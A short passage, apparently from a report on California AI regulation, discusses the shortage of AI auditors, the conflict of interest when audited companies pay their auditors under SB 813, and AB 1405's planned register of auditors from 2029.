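Finding auditors may be harder. Industry groups told Californian legislators in 2025 that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from then on unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers.
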